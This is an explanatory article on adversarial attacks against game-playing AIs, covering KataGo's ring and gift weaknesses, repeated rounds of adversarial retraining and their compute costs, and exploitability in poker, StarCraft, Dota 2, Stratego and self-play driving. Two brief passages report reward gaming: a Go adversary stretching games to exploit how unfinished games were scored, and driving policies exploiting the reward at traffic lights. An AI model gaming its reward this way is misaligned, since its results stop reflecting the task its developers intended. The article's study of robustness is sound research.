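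Counting liberties better could reduce the loss by at most that much, and it would take up capacity the network could use for fights that occur in almost every game. The real benefit is probably even smaller, because a copy of KataGo often doesn't attack a vulnerable ring, and then the result of the game doesn't reveal the mistake.

But scarcity does not explain why the error concerns rings in particular. The network must have learned something that carries over to near-copies of these positions and fails when the loop closes. Wu's double count is a plausible candidate. The transformer's failure suggests that the problem is not limited to convolutional networks, although the mixed network's better results suggest that a network's structure affects how severe the problem is.

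When Wang's team asked in the discussion with Wu whether the network or the training method was to blame, another commenter answered, "Why not both?" The commenter imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general but can learn to treat them as dangerous in the top left corner. An attacker could then switch to the top right, and while the network learned to defend that corner, it might lose what it had learned about the first. Such a network would encounter many rings and still never learn the general rule.

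On this view, the number of examples a network needs depends on how easily its structure lets it apply what it learns about one ring to others. If the scarcity of rings in training were the whole explanation, adding enough of them should protect KataGo against rings in general. If the network also generalises poorly, it should learn to handle the rings in its training data but remain vulnerable to rings of a different size, shape or location.

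## Adding the missing positions to training and attacking again

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have been adding ring positions to its training, which tests whether a shortage of them was the whole problem. The researchers who found the ring attack have trained new adversaries against the repaired networks and have also tried a much more extensive repair of their own. Both repairs protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on, but not against freshly trained adversaries, most of which still won by capturing rings.

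### KataGo's own repair

Positional adversarial training starts some self-play games from positions in which a known attack is under way. KataGo plays both sides to the end and learns from the game as it would from any other. At first, 0.08% of games started from such positions, which the developers wrote by hand after studying the original adversary. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged.

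The repair took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website. Before the repair, KataGo had lost every game under those conditions. Tseng and colleagues report that the repaired program eventually stopped losing to this adversary.

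The team then resumed the adversary's training, this time against the May 2023 network. After 168 million more steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 games (17.5%) at 100,000 visits, though with so few games the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 33%.

The retuned adversary still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. A player who understood why rings are vulnerable would recognize the danger anywhere on the board. The change suggests KataGo had learned something narrower, although the adversary might have moved its rings for other reasons.

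### Attacks on the later networks

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for more than twice as long. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against that month's strongest network. They started one from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It found one, which they called the gift attack, and won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, more than they consider necessary for superhuman play.

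The other adversary, called the continuous adversary, started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. Over several months, the researchers kept replacing its opponent with newer KataGo networks. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It captured rings with nearly the same arrangement of stones inside them every time. The researchers suspect that it repeated this arrangement because the repair had left fewer ways to win.

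In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and this fix worked faster than the first one. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

A third adversary then beat the May 2024 network by building bigger, more oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The researchers had again started from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network, and the extra training took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped, because games against an opponent that searches heavily required too much computation.

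| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Original, retuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Original, retuned | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
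| May 2024 | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The win rates of the newly trained ring adversaries rise from one network to the next, but this doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries had different starting points and different amounts of training. Each win rate is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve against that network.

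Pelrine, the team's 6-dan player, learned to carry out these attacks by hand against the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win by copying the continuous adversary against KataGo at 512 visits. In the failed games, KataGo responded to the danger in time. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes the game he won. He made one of his last threats against the ring double as a valuable capture elsewhere. KataGo gave up the stones he was threatening to cut off. It could still have saved the ring on its next turn, but it played somewhere else.

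The big ring was easier to copy. Pelrine succeeded after two failures, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits. So after a year of training on ring positions, the network still had a weakness that a person could exploit.

### How the gift attack works

The gift attack depends on positional superko, the rule that no move may recreate any earlier arrangement of stones on the board. The adversary first plays stones inside KataGo's territory that should eventually die. Then the following happens:

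1. The adversary's group has one eye and needs a second. KataGo has a single stone in the place where the second eye could form.
2. KataGo adds another stone next to it, for no benefit.
3. The adversary captures both stones with one move.
4. KataGo would now like to capture the stone that did this. But that would put the board back exactly as it was before step 2, so the rule forbids it.
5. KataGo has to play somewhere else. The adversary completes its second eye, and the group lives.

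The basic ko rule would allow the recapture, because it only forbids returning to the immediately preceding position. Some rule sets use situational superko, which forbids repeating an earlier position with the same player to move. It would also allow the recapture, since it was KataGo's turn before step 2 and would be the adversary's turn afterwards.

KataGo can escape at step 5 if it has a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer. The exchange changes the board, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. The adversary therefore has to avoid leaving such threats.

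In one sample game on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which made any further offer there a disastrous mistake. KataGo offered two stones there again at move 344. The adversary captured them, KataGo could not recapture, and the adversary's group was alive by move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

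This mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. KataGo with 512 visits still lost most of its games to the trained adversary. The attack is harder for a person to carry out. Pelrine succeeded against KataGo with one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo didn't make the mistake, even when he set up the right positions.

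KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves those rules currently forbid. The list helps little at step 2, because the forbidden recapture becomes an issue only two moves later. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He noted that similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the superko rule makes no difference. His best guess is that the network generalised from those harmless cases.

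The network had therefore trained on many positions that looked like the dangerous one, but not on the rare case in which the order of moves reverses the result. Rings are similar, since KataGo judges the position well until the loop closes. Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge the gift positions, so the repair for rings did not create this flaw, and nothing in that repair would have corrected it.

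Finding the gift attack took close supervision as well as computation. Partway through training, the adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the board as it stood. At one point 59% of games ended this way. The researchers started counting such games as losses, which cut the share to 22%, and then increased the penalty, which cut it to zero. Otherwise, the adversary might have learned to exploit the scoring of unfinished games instead of weaknesses in KataGo's play.

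### Nine rounds of defence and attack

Tseng and colleagues' own repair, iterated adversarial training, alternates between training the victim and training the adversary. They started with KataGo's June 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games or had used up its share of the computing budget.

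This is a stricter test of the missing-positions explanation than KataGo's repair because the victim plays a real attacker, which will capture a vulnerable ring. A copy of KataGo might leave the ring alone, and the mistake would go unpunished. The victim also faces many more attacks, since it played 18% of its training games against the adversary, about 225 times the 0.08% that KataGo's developers started with.

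The other 82% of games were self-play, to preserve the victim's ordinary skill. The victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the share of training data from self-play was

(82 × 2) / (82 × 2 + 18) ≈ 90%

In preliminary tests, the program often lost a lot of strength when self-play supplied 80% or less of the data. When self-play supplied 95% or more, it was slow to learn to beat the adversary.

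In every round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very poor Go. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds while learning about new kinds of ring, probably because its training data still included the games against those adversaries.

However, the adversary kept finding new rings. After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained one more adversary against the final victim. It won 59% of games against the victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had never trained against more than 512 visits. It also beat all the earlier victims, so those networks must have had the same weakness even when they withstood earlier attacks.

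The repair helped. The original adversary had won 97.3% of games against an unrepaired network at 4,096 visits. But the repair also seems to have made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The final repaired network lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits, a deficit of about 115 Elo points.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, but the rings differed in size, position and especially what was inside them. The first adversary put a small living group in the middle, and the second put a very large one there. In the fourth to sixth rounds, the adversary marked out its own territory and let the victim invade it, which cut off the group that would end up inside the ring. The seventh and eighth adversaries used ko fights inside the ring. The ninth also tried ko fights, then switched to a small diamond of stones.

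### Adversaries from outside the series

The ninth adversary came from a series trained against every earlier victim, an advantage an outsider would lack. The researchers therefore trained another adversary against the final victim alone, starting from the same early checkpoint that led to the gift attack. Its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

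This adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari and leads KataGo to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner can play on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari. Instead it connects the joint, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

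A second outside adversary started from the fully trained original and needed 211 more GPU-days. It passes for its first few moves, then builds a different ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

With thousands of visits, the final victim resisted both outsiders, but it was not safe at that level, because the ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The outsiders' training also stalled, and it is unclear whether more training would have helped. The original adversary had learned to beat KataGo with search only late in its training. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which adversaries would work against heavy search. Starting from an adversary that already worked against it seemed to help, but the adversary that passes at the start had that advantage and still failed.

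More search protects the repaired programs less than it should. When KataGo plays a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits, extra search quickly raises its win rate. It needs more extra search to reach the same win rate against the strongest ring adversaries, even though they are far weaker players than the copy.

### What attack and defence cost

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, so attacking took about 18 times as much compute as defending. The smallest round of defence training took only eight GPU-days.

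This ratio makes the defender's position look better than it is, because a defender cannot train against an attack until someone has found it. A developer who wants to fix a weakness before an opponent exploits it has to find the attack as well as make the repair, then repeat the process for the next weakness, while an attacker needs only one attack that works.

It is also useful to compare the cost of an attack with the cost of the program itself. A copy of any program wins half of its games against the original. Training a program from scratch in the same way should therefore always be enough to win half the time, and a relative cost of 100% is the most that any program could demand. The relative costs in these experiments were much lower:

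| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's training compared with the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big ring | 9% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Outsider using atari | 5% | 81% at 512 visits |

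These figures include all of an adversary's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from. An attacker who downloads an existing adversary needs to do only the extra training, which took 293 GPU-days for the big ring. The last two percentages slightly understate the attacks' share of compute, because the victim's total includes about 6,300 GPU-days used for the adversaries it trained against.

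### Too few rings, or too little learned from each

These results may mean that the repairs still cover too few kinds of ring. Each known attack stopped working once its positions entered training, so examples can correct the network. Easy attacks also seem to have become scarcer. The first-round adversary took 238 GPU-days to reach opponents with 1,024 visits, while the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits. The comparison is imperfect because the ninth adversary had to win more of its games before moving on to harder opponents. If this trend continued, enough rounds might leave no attacks that anyone has enough compute to find.

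The other reading is that the network doesn't generalise well from the rings in its training data. A player can beat the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues examined on KataGo, the ninth victim and the transformer in the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring dies. An amateur who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat the others. The final victim had trained against the original adversary and eight successors, yet at 4,096 visits it still lost most of its games to the next adversary.

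Tseng and colleagues turn this comparison into a standard they call human robustness. They imagine an observer who knows how the game will go and can ask an ordinary skilled player to take over from the program at any point, without telling the player what is coming. If the player would consistently and deliberately get a much better result than the program, the program is not human-robust. None of the repaired programs met this standard.

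Wu leans towards the second reading in Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says that a person can often grasp the idea after a few examples, but a network seems to need examples of many different combinations. He also describes another rule of thumb, besides counting liberties, that fails when a group forms a loop. Players call an eye false if the stones around it are not properly connected, because the owner may eventually have to fill it in to save some of them. As a rough guide, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, however, the stones around the eye can be connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false may be real. Players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon, and beginners also misjudge it until someone explains it.

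A rough calculation shows that the two readings are closely connected. If rings differ in eight features, such as size, number of liberties and kind of eye, and each feature has three possible values, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 kinds of ring. A network that learned the effect of each feature separately might need examples of only 24 feature values, while one that had to see every combination would need all 6,561. An attack and its repair took about 600 GPU-days on average over the nine rounds, so covering every kind at that rate would take about 3.9 million GPU-days, or about 180 times what KataGo's June 2022 network took to train.

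The number of kinds is unknown, and a network probably falls between these extremes, but Wu's description of the problem is closer to the second case. Even ordinary capturing races can involve any combination of shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, ko fights, and three or four groups at once. He expects some large ring with the right combination of features to always defeat the network, however many examples the developers add.

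Adding positions has worked well when the target was small. In 2019, according to Jane Street, KataGo spent a week on 28 graphics processors training from the position of a single famous problem that Go programs had all failed. It found several moves that human experts had missed. For the 9-by-9 board, Wu spent a few months training a special network on a wide range of positions, including many that KataGo had misjudged. The network improved a great deal, but he says that many lines in the resulting opening guide still have doubtful evaluations. According to KataGo's page of extra networks, the network has also lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes.

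On balance, the experiments support the claim that missing positions leave mistakes uncorrected, but not the hope that adding positions will remove the whole family of mistakes. Missing examples explain why KataGo failed against each particular attack, but the next attack worked because KataGo generalised poorly from the examples added to its training. Researchers could measure this generalisation directly by training on some kinds of ring, leaving others out, and seeing how quickly mistakes on the omitted kinds decline as the training set becomes more varied. The nine rounds come close to this, but each variation came from an adversary, so the researchers did not control which rings the victim was trained on.

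### Proposals that go beyond more examples

Tseng and colleagues suggest several other approaches, none of which they have tested on Go. The most direct is to find attacks with less computation, since attacks used nearly all of it in the nine rounds. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs the numbers inside a network during training, so nobody has to find a board position that causes the same disturbance. The network might then learn to cope with a wider range of attacks. But the disturbances have to resemble those that rings cause in the network, and it is not obvious that they would.

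Another proposal is to train a population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles, each new player trains to beat a mixture of the existing players, then joins them. Leagues of opponents in StarCraft use a related idea. Unlike ordinary self-play, such a system would reward an opponent for finding one strong player's weakness. The obvious difficulty is compute, because a population might need many specialists that each take as much compute to train as the original ring adversary.

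The researchers also mention DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's, so the size of Go's game tree alone does not rule the method out. An exact equilibrium policy would not respond to a ring with a losing move. But a network that only approximates one might misjudge positions its training rarely reached, and someone would have to train an adversary against it to find out.

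Finally, a program could keep learning while people play against it. A victim that changed after its first few losses would be a harder target than the frozen ones in these experiments. But it would still lose those first games, and it would have to learn much faster than KataGo did. Even the repair that needed the least compute, of the nine, took eight GPU-days, and the adversary found another kind of ring afterwards.

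### Where KataGo stands in late 2026

Wu reported in March 2026 that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. He also said that the underlying problem remains unsolved and nobody knows how to make a network truly reliable in such positions. Both statements fit the experiments, in which known attacks failed but new ones succeeded.

KataGo has changed a lot since the last published attack. When Tseng and colleagues attacked the May 2024 network, KataGo had just introduced a larger and stronger design, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to run it. Outside contributors added two more large networks in March and April 2026. In late August, KataGo's training site announced that self-play was about to switch to transformers, and in September it reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back.

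The site's release notes list bug fixes and improvements in strength, speed and reliability, but don't mention rings or any test against an adversary. The run still produces about 400,000 games a week. In 2023, Wu said that roughly three in a thousand games started from special positions. At that rate, KataGo plays about 1,200 such games a week, though the current share may be different.

KataGo's ratings can't show whether the weakness is gone. They come from more than two million games among KataGo's own networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to the site. The games involve a variety of networks to reduce the effect of rock-paper-scissors patterns. But the networks learn from much of the same data, and none has trained specifically to beat another, so they are unlikely to expose a mistake they share.

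Some networks tuned for competition may be less robust than the official ones. KataGo's page of extra networks describes one that competitive users trained privately in 2024. As of April 2025, it was at least about as strong as the official networks in normal games, but the page warns that it might lack later corrections for blind spots. Another small network, posted in September 2025, seems to have been tuned for matches against superhuman opponents. According to the page, it may play poorly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

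No one appears to have published an adversary trained against any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. Developers have had more than two years since then to add ring positions to the training data, so the old adversaries probably do badly against the newer networks. A newly trained adversary would probably still find a ring that works, at least against moderate search, since new adversaries did so against all three repaired KataGo networks that researchers tested, the final victim of the nine rounds, and the separate transformer program. No one knows how much search KataGo would now need to resist such an adversary.

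## Comparing tournament strength with exploitability in other games

The ring attack might be peculiar to Go, where a single pattern can stretch across the board and confuse a network that otherwise plays well. Checking this requires games where researchers have measured both a program's results against skilled rivals and its losses to an opponent built to beat it. Poker has the best measurements. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in one version and find a lower bound for it in another.

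### How poker programs compete

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards. Five shared cards appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. At the start, one player must put a big blind into the pot and the other a small blind of half that size. In limit poker the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit poker players can bet as many of their chips as they like.

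Researchers count winnings in milliblinds, or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. A player who folds (gives up the pot) at every opportunity loses 1,000 milliblinds on half the hands and 500 on the other half, or 750 on average. Strong professionals aim to win at least 50 per hand. The players swap positions after each hand, so perfect play by both sides averages zero. A program's exploitability is therefore its average loss to the best possible reply.

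Research groups began entering programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2006. The most popular approach was to build a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical, compute a policy close to equilibrium for that game, and use that policy in real poker. Competition results suggested that the approach was improving, but nobody had measured the exploitability of any serious entry.

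### Exact best replies in limit poker

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) measured exploitability in limit poker. The calculation works backwards from every way a hand can end. At each ending, it finds a value for each hand the opponent might hold by weighting the program's possible cards by the probability that the program would have reached that point with them. At each of the opponent's earlier decisions, it keeps the most valuable action, and at the program's decisions and the deals, it adds up the values of the branches. The value at the start of the game is the most that any opponent can win on average against the program.

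Limit poker has 9.17 × 10^17 game states, so visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Four shortcuts made the calculation practical:

- **Shared betting history.** The calculation follows only what an onlooker could see and handles all 1,326 possible private hands together. It therefore looks up the program's policy once instead of 1,326 times, for an estimated 110-fold speedup.
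- **Sorted hands.** Ranking the hands by strength avoids comparing every pair of them at the end, which makes that step 7.7 times faster.
- **Equivalent suits.** Many deals differ only in which suit is which. Treating them as one deal makes the tree 21.5 times smaller.
- **Parallel work.** The remaining calculation splits into 24,570 independent parts. It takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

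The programs' developers cooperated, so the researchers could compare results from the 2010 competition with exact exploitability. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (milliblinds per hand) | Exploitability (milliblinds per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
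| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Tournament strength and exploitability are related, since Littlerock did worst on both. Near the top, however, tournament results were a poor guide to exploitability. Rockhopper and Hyperborean.IRO were separated by about three milliblinds when they played each other, yet Rockhopper could lose more than twice as much as Hyperborean.IRO when each faced its best reply. PULPO was the second most exploitable program in the table, but it won the event that rewarded total winnings against all entrants. Its developers had chosen to accept higher exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents.

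These figures measure how much an attacker who knows a program's entire policy could win. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent without that knowledge is unlikely to win as much, so the figures don't predict how much a person would win against these programs.

The measurements also showed that further training eventually made the programs do worse against the best reply. Their exploitability in real poker fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, even though they kept improving in the simplified game.

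Once researchers could measure exploitability, they could work on reducing it directly. By 2015 the program Cepheus had essentially solved limit poker, using more than 900 processor-years of computation. So a program that does well in competition need not be highly exploitable, at least in a game small enough to compute.

### A simple attacker in no-limit poker

No-limit poker can have more than 10^160 decision points, too many to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead introduces a simple attacker called local best response. The attacker needs no training, but it can look up the probability that the program would take each action with each possible hand.

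The attacker starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If the program would rarely raise with a particular hand, that hand becomes unlikely after a raise.

To choose its own action, the attacker assumes that nobody will bet again after the next exchange. If w is its chance of winning at the end, the value of calling is

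value(call) = w × pot − (1 − w) × cost of calling

For a bet or raise of size b, let f be the chance that the program folds and w′ the attacker's chance of winning if it doesn't:

value(bet) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (cost of calling + b)]

Suppose the pot holds four big blinds, and the attacker can check for free and wins half the time. Checking is then worth two big blinds. If a bet of four big blinds makes the program fold 40% of the time, and the attacker wins 45% of the remaining hands, betting is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 8 − 0.55 × 4) = 2.44 big blinds, so the attacker bets.

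This is a crude way to play, but every move is legal. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The 2016 competition had been close. Slumbot came second, losing to the winner by 12 milliblinds per hand, and Act1 came third, losing to both by an average of 17. Against the simple attacker, Slumbot lost about 4,020 and Act1 about 3,300, far more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Two older competition programs from the University of Alberta lost even more.

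The third-placed program again looked less exploitable than the program that had beaten it. That comparison is weaker than the one in limit poker, because both figures are lower bounds and a better attacker might reverse the order. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the winner, Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its policy to fit the competition's disk limit.

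The attacker's results depended heavily on its settings. It won 763 milliblinds per hand from Slumbot when it considered 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 3,763 when it used them only in the last two rounds. Another program distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 milliblinds per hand to it when limited to those sizes, and won 2,403 when it could use others. As with the Go adversary, a failed attack could simply mean that the attacker was not good enough yet.

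Poker supports the broader point that programs can do well against rivals and still lose heavily to a specialist attacker, but it gives less clear support to the explanation that rivals never visit the positions where programs fail. The attacker could win heavily with bet sizes the programs had almost certainly planned for, so most of the loss came from the programs treating different hands as identical, and those hands occur all the time. Rivals failed to punish these mistakes, probably because they used similar simplifications and were trying to play near-equilibrium poker instead of looking for a particular opponent's errors.

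Programs soon moved away from this design. DeepStack, published in 2017, recalculated its policy during each hand, and the same simple attacker lost to it. This was a clear improvement over the earlier programs, but it did not show that DeepStack was close to unexploitable.

### Training the attacker in many games

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb for poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a trained network and a tree search, a method similar to the one used against KataGo. In games with hidden cards, the search also samples the opponent's possible hands according to their exact probabilities.

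They first tried the method where they knew the right answer. In a card-bidding game called Goofspiel and on small versions of the board game Scotland Yard, it achieved at least 94.9% of the best possible result against policies close to equilibrium. They then turned to stronger programs:

| Game | Program attacked | Trained opponent's result |
|---|---|---|
| No-limit poker | A reproduction of Slumbot | Won 1,259 milliblinds per hand |
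| Go | AlphaZero, standard version | Won about 20% of games |
| Go | AlphaZero, alternative version | Won about 40% of games |
| Go | AlphaZero, after training against more search in steps | Won about 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits |

The poker result is well below what the hand-designed attacker won from the original Slumbot, so a general method does not necessarily find the largest weakness.

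In Go, the two versions of AlphaZero differed in how they learned to estimate the result. The standard version won 23.25% of games against the alternative, a deficit of 207 Elo points. Yet the trained attacker won about twice as often against the alternative as against the standard version, so the version that won their match was also easier to exploit.

But neither attacker won half its games, so those two results don't prove that either version falls short of perfect play. They show only which version was easier to beat with that amount of training. The 65% result at 800 visits does show a shortfall of at least 15 percentage points.

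In simple games with known solutions, researchers can check for mistakes more directly, without relying on an attacker to reach them. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and mathematicians know the correct move in every position. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study that used Nim to measure a program's mistakes and concluded that learning patterns was not enough to master such games. This kind of check isn't possible in full-size Go or no-limit poker, where nobody can list the correct answers.

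### AlphaStar's league and the Dota 2 programs

If opponents trained to beat everyone don't expose a program's mistakes, one remedy is to train some opponents to beat only that program. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II. Its training league contained main agents, which had to do well against the whole league, and main exploiters, which trained only to beat the current main agents. An exploiter could use a strategy that would fail against every other opponent, and the main agents then had to learn to defend against it. DeepMind also reset the exploiters regularly so that they could look for new weaknesses.

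An early version of the league produced agents that beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. In a live game in January 2019, MaNa faced a newer agent that had to move its view around the map as a person does. MaNa repeatedly flew a few units into the agent's base and lifted them out when its army came back to defend. The agent kept turning its whole army around instead of leaving a suitable defence at home, and MaNa won.

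A strong player found this weakness during an ordinary match, without help from a trained adversary. Skilled opponents can therefore expose a flaw if good play leads to it, and harassing an enemy base is standard StarCraft strategy. DeepMind later expanded the league, and AlphaStar reached the top level on the public server, above 99.8% of ranked players. But it played there anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study one fixed program and plan against it.

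The public had more opportunity to find flaws in programs for Dota 2, a game in which two sides try to destroy each other's base. In 2017 OpenAI's program for one-on-one play beat leading professionals. Other players then found they could lure the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map until the program lost its tower. OpenAI Five, the later program for teams of five, beat the reigning world champions in 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. A few teams beat it, but the win rate doesn't show whether they used odd strategies that exploited a flaw or played well.

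### Stratego and the newest self-play programs

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A program that always follows the same pattern reveals where its pieces are, so good play has to be partly random.

DeepMind (2022) announced that its program DeepNash had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site. It won 42 of the 50 games that counted. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most top players had left the site by then. The remaining opponents did not know they were facing a program, or that its strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked people who played it. The online ranking had overstated its strength, which is a different problem from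 a hidden flaw.

Sokota and colleagues designed a tougher test for their program, Ataraxos. They arranged 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and told him the program would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to study it between games and was paid extra for wins and draws. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, another former world champion considered this arrangement a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

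This is better evidence of robustness than a normal match, because Niemeijer had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses. Still, he played only 20 games, while the Go adversary that used rings trained on about a million. An opponent who scores less than half also provides no useful lower bound on exploitability. No one appears to have published an adversary trained against Ataraxos, although its code is public.

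One of the researchers' experiments shows how much weaker a program can become by relying on its own style of play. Ataraxos's search assumes that both players will move as its network would. The search normally stays close to the network's original move probabilities, and it raises the program's rating from 2,095 without search to 2,218. When the researchers removed that restraint, the rating fell to 1,733. The search had adapted to quirks of the network that other opponents did not share.

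Ataraxos learned by a fairly general form of self-play. Researchers had long assumed that methods grounded in game theory would do clearly better in games with hidden information. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* reports that researchers have now tested this assumption. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also describes a general method, used for an online strategy game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the program came first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results show that the program is strong, but they have the same limit as KataGo's record against professionals.

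### Driving policies

Researchers have also used self-play to train driving policies, with copies of a policy sharing a simulated road. Gigaflow, published in 2025, is the best-known example. *TerraZero* (2026) credits self-play under varied conditions with making Gigaflow's policies robust, but notes that all of Gigaflow's maps were artificial and all its vehicles handled the same way.

Exploitability applies only loosely to driving, because other drivers gain nothing when a policy fails. A closer equivalent is whether the policy can cope with drivers unlike itself. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce effective conventions that don't fit with how people drive. *SPACeR* (2025) also lists this among the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. The situations missing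 from training are ordinary human driving, so the problem can appear without anyone behaving unusually. Cornelisse and colleagues addressed it by adding a small amount of human data, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human drivers who were not in the training data.

More visits would not correct every failure, because a policy may not learn the right behavior if the reward doesn't encourage it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies similarly to Gigaflow but got worse benchmark results. They traced part of the gap to policies that exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to halt at stop signs.

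Self-play can also reach situations that skilled behaviour avoids. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two policies that start near the edge of the road. The one trained to imitate expert drivers ran off the road, while the one trained by self-play slowed down and steered back. Recordings of experts contain few such recoveries because experts rarely get that close to the edge, but self-play produces many. The mechanism is the same as in Go, except that here self-play supplies the missing situations. Drifting towards the edge takes only a small error by one car, whereas forming a vulnerable ring in Go takes dozens of coordinated moves.

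| Game and program | Evidence of strength | Evidence of exploitability | Who found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit poker: Rockhopper | Top-ranked in the 2010 competition | Loses 300 milliblinds per hand to the best reply | Researchers, by exact calculation |
| No-limit poker: Slumbot | Second in the 2016 competition | Loses about 4,020 milliblinds per hand | A simple attacker that could query its policy |
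| Go: AlphaZero replica | Near or above top professionals at 800 visits | Loses 65% of games at 800 visits | A trained opponent |
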